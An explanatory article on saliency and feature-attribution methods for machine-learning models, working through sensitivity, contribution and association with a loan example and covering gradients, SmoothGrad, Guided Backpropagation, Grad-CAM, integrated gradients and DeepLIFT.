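# Saliency methods for attributing model outputs to inputs, and the problem of suppressor features

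## What an attribution map says about a model

Saliency methods, also called feature attribution methods, score each part of a machine-learning model's input by its importance to the model's output. For a model that classifies photographs, the result is usually a heatmap in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. For a model that processes text, it is a passage with some words highlighted. These methods are the dominant approach in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. (In research on human vision, a "saliency map" shows the regions where people's eyes settle first.) Saliency methods define importance differently, so two of them can disagree about the same prediction even if neither contains an error.

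### Basic terms

A model is a function that turns an input into a number. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a neural network that predicts outcomes for patients in critical care. Developers fit the network to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then apply it to new patients. Each component of the input, such as the patient's age or an existing illness, is a feature. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and in a language model they are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The target is what the developers train the model to predict, in this case whether the patient dies. The output is the model's estimate of the target.

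The target, which is a fact about the patient, is easy to confuse with the output, which is a fact about the model. A feature can be related to one without being related to the other. An image classifier has a separate output for each category, so each map refers to one category, and the maps for "dog" and "cat" may look quite different for the same photograph.

An attribution score is the number a method assigns to a feature to express its importance to an output. An attribution map, or saliency map, arranges the scores for all of an input's features in the shape of that input. Scores can be positive or negative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colour scheme, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. Some methods discard the sign.

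Many attribution methods compare the input with a reference input, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a training example, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and it identifies the baseline as one of five places where they occur.

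A local method scores the features of one input, while a global method scores them once for the whole model. In the critical-care example, a global method gives age one score for all patients, while a local method scores it separately for each patient. Heatmaps of photographs are local. In the older literature, Ancona and colleagues use the same words differently. They call an attribution "local" if it describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and "global" if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the words in a similar way.

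### What people use maps for

Haufe and colleagues sort the purposes of attribution into three groups. The most common is checking a model and its data. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis more if the map highlights tissue she would also call cancerous, and may reject the model if the map highlights something known to be unrelated to cancer. An auditor may want to confirm that race or gender has no influence on a decision. Maps have also helped researchers find confounding, in which an outside factor creates a correlation in the training data that may not hold when the model is used. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied one such case, in which the correlated feature was a watermark in the images.

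Scientists hope that attribution maps will lead to discoveries. If a disease depends on a complicated interaction among genes that nobody has yet linked to it, a model might use that interaction even though classical statistics would miss it. A map might then point to the genes involved, and researchers could test their role in a new experiment.

Other users want to know what to change. A bank that refuses a loan might use attribution to tell the applicant which changes, such as a higher salary, would get the loan approved. Intensive care doctors might look for a medication they could adjust to lower a patient's risk of death. Haufe and colleagues point out that people who use maps this way typically assume the intervention will affect the target as well as the model's output. In the loan example, they assume that a higher salary would make the applicant more likely to repay, as well as more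 likely to be approved.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The loan case is simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose that a bank wants to predict what percentage of a loan an applicant will repay. Its model takes three features: yearly income in thousands of euros, the number of payments that the applicant missed in the past year, and savings in thousands of euros. The model is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

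predicted percentage = 50 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments + 0 × savings

One applicant earns 90,000 euros, has missed one payment and has 30,000 euros in savings. The output is 50 + 45 − 10, or 85 percent.

Importance can mean sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes a little and everything else stays the same. This is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the feature, and the gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. One more missed payment lowers the prediction by 10 points, while another thousand euros of income raises it by half a point, so missed payments rank first. But the ranking depends on the units. If the bank had recorded income in units of 100,000 euros, its weight would be 50, and income would rank first. Pixels all share one scale, so this is less of a problem for images than for tables.

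Sensitivity describes how the prediction would change if the input changed, but it does not explain the prediction itself. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car-detection network, where the gradient shows what would make the image "more/less a car", not what makes it a car. In the bank's model, the sensitivities are the same for a rich applicant and a poor one. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a corresponding result for a regression model, where plain gradients gave the features with a linear effect nearly the same score at every input. The paper judges plain gradients unsuitable for measuring effects on an individual prediction.

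A feature's contribution is the share of the output it accounts for, relative to a baseline. Here the baseline is an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, has missed no payments and has 10,000 euros in savings. The model predicts 70 percent for this person, 15 points less than for the applicant above. Income accounts for +25 points of the difference (50 thousand euros at half a point per thousand), and the missed payment for −10. Income now ranks first. The contributions add up to the 15-point difference between the two predictions, a property called completeness.

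Ancona and colleagues give another example of such a reversal. In their model of an investor's capital after ten years, each dollar in the first investment grows to 1.05 dollars and each dollar in the second grows to 10. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these rates and choose the second. But if an investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 dollars of the final capital comes from the first and only 10,000 from the second.

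Because contributions are shares of a total, users can also add them up. Montavon and colleagues sum the scores of a pixel's three colour values to get one score for the pixel. They also describe a study that summed scores inside and outside the box around an object to measure how far a classifier relied on the background. But contributions depend on the baseline, so the applicant's income of 90,000 euros contributes nothing if the reference applicant earns the same amount.

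### Association with the target

Both calculations used only the bank's formula and no data on whether people repay their loans. The third meaning of importance is association, where a feature is important if it carries information about the target.

Covariance is a simple measure of association that shows whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. For example, suppose four past borrowers had savings of 0, 10, 20 and 30 thousand euros and repaid 40, 80, 60 and 100 percent of their loans, respectively. Average savings are 15 thousand euros and average repayment is 70 percent. Multiplying each borrower's differences from these two averages gives 450, −50, −50 and 450, and the covariance is the mean of these products, 200. It is positive because borrowers with more savings mostly repaid more. A negative covariance would mean that one quantity tends to fall as the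 other rises. Because covariance depends on the units, statisticians often divide it by the standard deviations of the two quantities, which measure how widely values spread around their average. The result is the correlation, which is always between −1 and 1 and is 0.8 in this example.

Savings therefore carry information about repayment, although the model gives them a weight of zero. The zero weight is not necessarily a mistake. If people with higher incomes also save more, savings may add no information beyond what income provides.

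| Feature | Sensitivity of the output | Contribution for this applicant | Association with repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 points per thousand euros | +25 points | Yes |
| Missed payments | −10 points per payment | −10 points | Yes |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A model can also use a suppressor, a feature that is statistically independent of the target but still improves the prediction. The suppressor is related to noise in an informative feature, so the model can use it to cancel that noise. A negative score shows only that a feature lowers the output, not that it is a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues argue that all three uses of maps depend on an association between the highlighted features and the target, which many popular methods do not guarantee.

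Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probability of any value of the other. Independent quantities always have zero covariance, but dependent quantities can have zero covariance too. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the standard example, in which a feature X follows a bell curve around zero and the target is its square. X determines the target exactly, but their covariance is zero because the target is large for both large positive and large negative values of X, so the upward and downward trends cancel.

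*xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes a feature's association with the target when taken alone (marginal association) from the information it adds when the other features are already known (conditional association). In the bank's example, savings can have marginal association without conditional association. Raskutti and colleagues show that the reverse is also possible, using a target that depends on whether two random bits differ. For example, if the target is whether two fair coins show different faces, neither coin alone gives any information about it, but together they determine it. A method that looked only for marginal association would score both coins at zero, and few people would accept that as a measure of their importance. Requiring marginal association is therefore risky when features act only in combination, though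 it is reasonable when they act separately.

### How far the meanings come apart

Raskutti and colleagues group sensitivity and contribution as functional relevance, since both depend only on the model's formula, and distinguish this from statistical relevance. They add predictive relevance, which is the loss of accuracy when developers have to do without the feature, and causal relevance, which is the effect on the target of changing the feature in the world. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) also distinguishes the output's sensitivity to a feature from the feature's predictiveness, and claims that its method is the first general-purpose one to base local scores on predictiveness.

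Some of these notions coincide under favourable conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature appears in the true formula for the target exactly when it is conditionally associated with the target, provided that the features determine the target without noise, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions hold. Real data seldom meet either of the first two conditions.

In their simulations, each artificial dataset had 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. In one dataset, three features produced the target and three others were near copies that played no part in it. Correlation scored the copies as important, which is correct if the question is marginal association. Knockoffs, a selection method that looks for conditional association, gave them scores of zero. In another dataset, each original feature and its copy entered the formula equally. Integrated gradients, a method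 that computes contributions, gave the copies high scores, but dropping one feature at a time had almost no effect, because either member of a pair could replace the other. For methods that need a prediction function, such as integrated gradients, the simulations used the true formula instead of a trained model, so the copies' high scores cannot be the result of poor training.

### From sensitivity analysis to image heatmaps

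Sensitivity came first. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) traces scoring inputs by their squared partial derivatives to Dimopoulos and colleagues in 1995 and Gevrey and colleagues in 2003, and Montavon and colleagues mention early applications in medical diagnosis, ecology and predicting which chemicals cause mutations. The images that made the subject popular arrived with deep networks. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, computed the gradient of a category's score with respect to every pixel, and drew the gradient's size as a picture. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used a more direct method, sliding a grey patch across the image and recording how the probability of the correct category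 changed with the patch's position. Simonyan and colleagues justified their map with a linear model, where they considered it easy to see that the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. Applied to the bank's formula, that rule measures sensitivity, so it ranks missed payments above income for every applicant and gives savings a zero.

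## Gradient maps and their variants

Simonyan and colleagues applied the sensitivity calculation from the bank example to a deep network, and the resulting map is usually called the plain gradient. Later gradient methods multiply the derivatives by the input, average them over noisy copies of the image, discard some of them, or compute them at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels.

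### From a class score to a heatmap

An image classifier produces its answer in two stages. It first computes a score for each class, also called a logit, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

Here x is the image, S_c(x) is the score of class c, P_c(x) is its probability, and the sum runs over all classes. If the only classes are "dog" with a score of 3 and "cat" with a score of 1, the probability of "dog" is 88 percent.

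To make a map for "dog", the user picks the dog score and differentiates it with respect to every pixel. Software does this by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works backward through the layers, multiplying by the derivatives of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Developers use the same algorithm in training to find out how to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The map then shows the size of each derivative:

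score of pixel i = |∂S_c/∂x_i|

A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. For small changes to an image, the network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are these derivatives, so Simonyan and colleagues could extend their argument about linear models to it. The approximation may fail for larger changes, such as removing an object from the picture.

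"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the class score instead of the probability because the probability of "dog" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. The paper gives this reason for a related technique, which generates an image with the highest possible score for a class, and reports that images generated from probabilities looked less clear.

Taking the absolute value of the gradient hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, possibly because a ball's derivatives are negative when it is dark on a bright background and positive when it is white on a dark one. The sign is informative in a set of handwritten digits that are always white. They also capped the highest values in the map at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels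 can otherwise leave the rest almost black.

### Saturation

A feature can have a large effect on the output and still have a derivative of zero. Consider a function of one feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1 compared with a baseline of x = 0, but the gradient is 0 because a small change in x has no effect. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity at that point, but a user who wants to know the feature's contribution would conclude from it that the feature did nothing. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients at points between the baseline and the input.

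The softmax saturates too. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own score is P_c(1 − P_c), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent but about 0.001 at 99.9 percent. Gradients of probabilities therefore almost vanish when the network is confident.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives a score closer to a contribution:

score of feature i = x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

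For the bank's applicant, this gives 90 × 0.5 = 45 points for income, −10 for the missed payment and 0 for savings. These are the exact contributions relative to a baseline in which every feature is zero. The earlier figure for income was +25 because that calculation used a baseline income of 40,000 euros. In a nonlinear model, the contributions are no longer guaranteed to be exact. In the saturation example, the method gives 2 × 0 = 0, the same as the plain gradient.

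Smilkov and colleagues point out that when gradients are multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If black is encoded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplication also makes maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself, because an edge between black and white can appear in the map even if the gradients have no edge there.

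Gradient times input depends on which input value is encoded as zero, and that choice is a convention. Suppose one network encodes black as 0 and white as 1, and a pixel with value x adds 3x to the score. A second network encodes black as −1 and white as 0 and adds 3x + 3, so its outputs are the same. Gradient times input gives a white pixel 3 in the first network and 0 in the second, and a black pixel 0 in the first and −3 in the second. The plain gradient is 3 in every case. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports an experiment of this kind with handwritten digits, in which plain gradients gave identical maps for the two encodings and gradient times input gave different ones.

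### Noise and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots, with only a rough concentration around the object. One explanation is that the derivatives of a deep network change sharply with tiny changes in the input. Most image networks contain rectifiers, units that compute max(0, t) from their input t. The slope of a rectifier jumps from 0 to 1 as t becomes positive, so the gradient of a network with many thousands of these units jumps whenever one of them switches on or off. Training rewards correct outputs and usually puts no direct limit on how fast the gradient varies.

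*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a sine wave to show that a function's output does little to restrict its slope. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for such fluctuations in a real network. They moved from one photograph to a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell apart from it, and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially. They concluded that an average over the neighbourhood would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

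SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × Σ_k M(x + noise_k)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise added. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

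SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient in a sample of 200 images, but the researchers judged this by eye. They acknowledged that the scattered dots could accurately show the pixels the network relies on, in which case smoothing would hide something real. Smoothing also does little about saturation. In the example above, with x = 2 and σ = 0.4, a noisy copy falls below 1, where the slope is 1, only about 0.6 percent of the time, so the average gradient is about 0.006.

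The added noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. A pixel that is already black falls below the minimum value in half of the copies, and the network was not trained on such values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and proposes a sampling method that avoids them.

### Changing the backward pass

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that reduce noise by adding noise, like SmoothGrad, from methods that alter backpropagation. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation belong to the second group. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show what kinds of input excite a particular part of a network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*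 (2014) as a variant that works for more types of network.

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ from the plain gradient in how they treat rectifiers. When backpropagation reaches a rectifier, it has computed R, the derivative of the class score with respect to the rectifier's output. The plain gradient passes R on if the rectifier's input was positive, and otherwise passes on 0, because a rectifier that is off has a slope of 0. DeconvNet ignores the rectifier's input and passes R on only if R is positive. Guided Backpropagation passes R on only if both the input and R are positive.

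| Rectifier's input | R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation produces crisp maps in which fur, eyes and outlines are easy to recognise. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that these maps depend little on the class being explained. Using a photograph of a tabby cat, they made maps for the network's top class and for randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed a great deal from class to class, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed.

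The explanation starts from a small, untrained network with random weights. Each filter is a random pattern that the network compares with patches of the image. Guided Backpropagation adds up only the filters that responded positively to a patch, and gives them only positive weights. Those filters resemble the patch slightly more than chance, so the sum of many of them looks like the patch, and the complete map looks like the photograph. The plain gradient adds up the same filters with both positive and negative weights, so the resemblance cancels out and only noise remains. The proof covers random weights, but the tabby experiment used a trained network. Randomization tests replace a network's trained weights with random ones to check whether other methods fail in the same way.

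### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which takes its gradients at a late layer of the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where it responded. Researchers call this grid a feature map or channel, although its entries are internal values, not features of the input. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its channels tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still record where these are.

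The method first gives each channel a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over all the cells of the channel:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)

A_k(i,j) is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The method then adds up the channels using these weights and replaces negative results with zero:

map(i,j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k × A_k(i,j))

Suppose one channel responds to floppy ears and is 4 in the top left cell, while another responds to whiskers and is 3 in the bottom right. All their other cells are 0. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. Negative sums are then set to 0, so the dog map shows 2 and 0. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and found that maps without this step located objects less well. The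 step also hides evidence against the class, such as the whiskers in this example.

In the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a 16 by 16 block, so the heatmap is a set of soft blobs. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Given Nie and colleagues' results, the fine detail may come largely from the photograph, even where the coarse map depends on the class.

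Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. The boxes had an error rate of 56.5 percent, against 61.1 percent for plain gradients on the same network, though the two methods turned maps into boxes differently. Accurate boxes also do not show that a map explains the output, since a network might recognise a boat mainly by the water around it.

### Class scores and the softmax

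Most of these maps explain a class score, but the network's answer depends only on how the scores compare with each other. Srinivas and Fleuret build their main objection on this. Take any function g(x) of the input and add it to every class score. The softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

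Every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

For example, let the dog score be 2x₁ and the cat score x₂. The gradient of the dog score is 2 for x₁ and 0 for the other features. Adding 10x₃ to both scores gives x₃ a gradient of 10, the largest of any feature, although x₃ has no effect on any probability. The original map is also misleading, because x₂ gets a gradient of 0 even though increasing it makes "dog" less probable.

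Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on a standard image network. For g, they used ten times the sum of the last pooling layer's values in the top left corner. On the altered network, Grad-CAM maps based on pre-softmax scores highlighted the top left corner whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The change did not affect the network's outputs or the Grad-CAM maps based on probabilities. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training objective depends only on the probabilities.

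Ordinary networks have no such added term, and their gradient maps often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation in which the scores can also be read as a model of the images themselves, with exp(S_c(x)) proportional to how likely image x is among images of class c. The gradient of the score shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. If this implied model happens to match real images, its gradients will be concentrated on the object.

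One experiment tested this with four networks trained on small photographs in 100 categories. One was trained normally, one had extra training to improve the match with real images, one had training to worsen it, and one had a penalty on large gradients. The pixels with the smallest gradients were then replaced by the average colour, and the remaining accuracy was measured. The networks with the improved match and the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with the worsened match kept the least. The gradients of the two best networks also identified unimportant pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. This supports the idea that the maps partly describe the images rather than the particular network, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce a match at all.

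A bright pixel in a class-score map therefore doesn't by itself show that the pixel affects the choice between classes. A user who wants to know why the network preferred "dog" to "cat" can subtract the cat score from the dog score, which cancels g, and differentiate the result. In the example, this gives 2 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. Differentiating the probability also removes g, but is subject to saturation. The objection doesn't apply to models with a single output, such as the bank's, because they have no other scores to compare. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients to interpret classifiers. Where these gradients must be used, they recommend networks trained like their two best ones.

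Researchers disagree about whether gradient methods work better in practice with pre-softmax scores or post-softmax probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities and expect integrated gradients to be more robust with them, but say that Grad-CAM may do better with scores because of saturation. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead reports that Grad-CAM and its relatives tend to do better with probabilities, while methods like integrated gradients tend to do better with scores. A map is hard to interpret unless its caption identifies which output it explains.

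### Use in 2025 and 2026

In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) call Grad-CAM the most used tool for convolutional networks that process images. They chose it over pixel-level methods, which they consider too sensitive to generic edges and other fine patterns, and paired it with Eigen-CAM, which needs no gradients. They left out two other variants, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, citing instability or inefficiency. They describe both Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM as heuristics without solid theoretical backing.

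Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey includes both gradient methods and relatives of Grad-CAM. Researchers therefore still discuss these methods, but the survey doesn't show how often anyone uses them. For classifiers, Sarpong and Commey define the output to be explained as the score before the softmax. Arrighi and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps use the same score, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection still applies to current work.

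## Methods that divide the whole output among the features

In the saturation example, gradient times input gives the only feature a score of 0, although that feature raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are meant to account for the whole output.

### Completeness

Completeness, which held in the bank example, requires that for every input x and baseline x′:

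Σ_i score_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat completeness as a check that a method leaves nothing out. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, for example to set insurance premiums from credit data, and not only to pick the most likely class. Completeness also gives scores a unit, so the bank applicant's +25 for income means 25 percentage points of predicted repayment. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise treats completeness as the basis for interpreting a score's size and sign.

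The DeepLIFT paper calls this property summation-to-delta, and game theorists call it efficiency. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses a related rule, conservation, in which the scores add up to the output itself. The two rules agree if the output at the baseline is zero.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start at the baseline and move to the input in a straight line. A number α, which runs from 0 to 1, marks the position on the line:

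x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′)

When α grows by a tiny amount dα, feature i changes by (x_i − x′_i)dα. This changes the output by the same amount times the partial derivative for feature i. Adding up these changes over all features and all steps gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients assigns each feature the part of the total that came through its own derivative:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x(α)) dα

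The integral is the average derivative along the line. Completeness holds because the method divides every change in the output along the line among the features.

For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

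Software replaces the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. In this example, five points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

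### The axioms and what they exclude

When a map looks wrong, the model or the attribution method may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment to tell which. They therefore argued from axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have.

Their sensitivity axiom covers an input that differs from the baseline in only one feature. If the outputs differ, that feature must get a score other than zero. Plain gradients and gradient times input both fail in the saturation example. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation fail on this network, which will be called network A:

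A = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

With x₁ at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. But both methods give x₂ a score of 0 for every input, because the signal that reaches x₂ in the backward pass is negative and they discard it.

Implementation invariance requires equal scores for any two networks that give the same output for every input. Training can produce different weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and Sundararajan and colleagues saw no reason for the scores to change with the weights. Plain gradients satisfy this axiom because a derivative depends only on the function, but DeepLIFT does not satisfy it.

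Completeness implies sensitivity, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, it must receive the whole difference in output. Completeness also excludes some methods that pass the sensitivity test. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both features are 1, with a baseline of 0. Resetting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a method that resets one feature at a time gives both features 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5.

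Many curved paths from baseline to input satisfy the same axioms. Sarpong and Commey mention paths that adapt to the model and paths through blurred versions of an image. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. Two features should get the same score if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line guarantees this. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, cite later work by Lundstrom and colleagues that found flaws in the theoretical case for integrated gradients.

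Shapley values, which average over many paths, also satisfy the axioms. They give different attributions from integrated gradients for a model that outputs the smaller of two features. With a baseline of zero, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole output of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider it misleading to credit only one feature, because the output depends on both.

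### Choosing a baseline

Because of the factor (x_i − x′_i), a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, just as gradient times input does when black is encoded as 0.

Consider an image with two pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. One pixel belongs to a black ball and the other to a white background. The model detects dark balls by subtracting the ball pixel's brightness from the background pixel's, so its output for this image is 1. It outputs 0 for an image that is entirely black, grey or white.

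| Baseline | Score of the ball pixel | Score of the background pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three maps satisfy completeness, but a user who saw only the first would conclude that the model ignores the ball.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, but in this example black, grey and white all qualify. They chose black for photographs, though they acknowledged that an image of random noise also contains no objects. For text, they replaced each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network, with a vector of zeros. This vector corresponds to no real word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

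An explicit baseline solves the encoding problem of gradient times input. Of the two earlier networks, the first encoded black as 0 and the second as −1. With a black baseline in both, integrated gradients attributes 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 to a white pixel in the first and 3 × (0 − (−1)) = 3 in the second. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as a separate axiom, affine scale invariance.

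Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, avoids the choice of a single baseline. It draws baselines at random from a dataset and averages the integrated gradients over them:

EG_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′))

The software can draw a new baseline and a new position on the line each time instead of computing a full path for every baseline. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows for random baselines in general.

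If three quarters of the baselines in the two-pixel example are black and one quarter are white, the ball pixel scores 0.25 and the background pixel 0.75. The user must now choose a collection of images instead of a single image. A bank faces the same choice when it decides whether to compare an applicant with all past borrowers or only with those who repaid in full. If those who repaid had higher incomes, the applicant's income gets a lower score when the bank compares the applicant only with them.

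### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also explains a difference from a baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call the reference, but it needs only one backward pass. They suggest choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

The software runs the network on the reference and on the input and records how much the value of each unit differs. It then works backward with multipliers, which take the place of derivatives. For a connection, the multiplier is the weight. For a rectifier, the Rescale rule sets it to

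multiplier = (output − reference output) / (input − reference input)

The software multiplies and adds these numbers as in backpropagation, then multiplies each feature's result by that feature's difference from the reference.

In the saturating function, the rectifier's input is 1 − x. Between the reference and x = 2, this input falls from 1 to −1 and the rectifier's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1/−2, or 0.5. The signal also passes through two weights of −1, whose product is 1, so the feature's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

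Ancona and colleagues explain that DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients. It estimates the average derivative along the whole path in a single step, by replacing the derivative at each rectifier with the average derivative between the rectifier's reference value and its actual value. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most of their tests, but it failed in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, when these contained units that multiply two signals. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule does not satisfy completeness in such networks.

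The shortcut also breaks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare network A with a second network:

B = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks have the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores in A, but it gives 2 and −1 in B, because B subtracts the 1 at an earlier rectifier, which changes the multipliers.

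Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases like the smaller-of-two-features model. It separates the positive and negative parts of a rectifier's input. It measures the effect of the positive part with and without the negative part, averages the two results, and treats the negative part the same way. In the smaller-of-two-features model, each feature then gets half the output.

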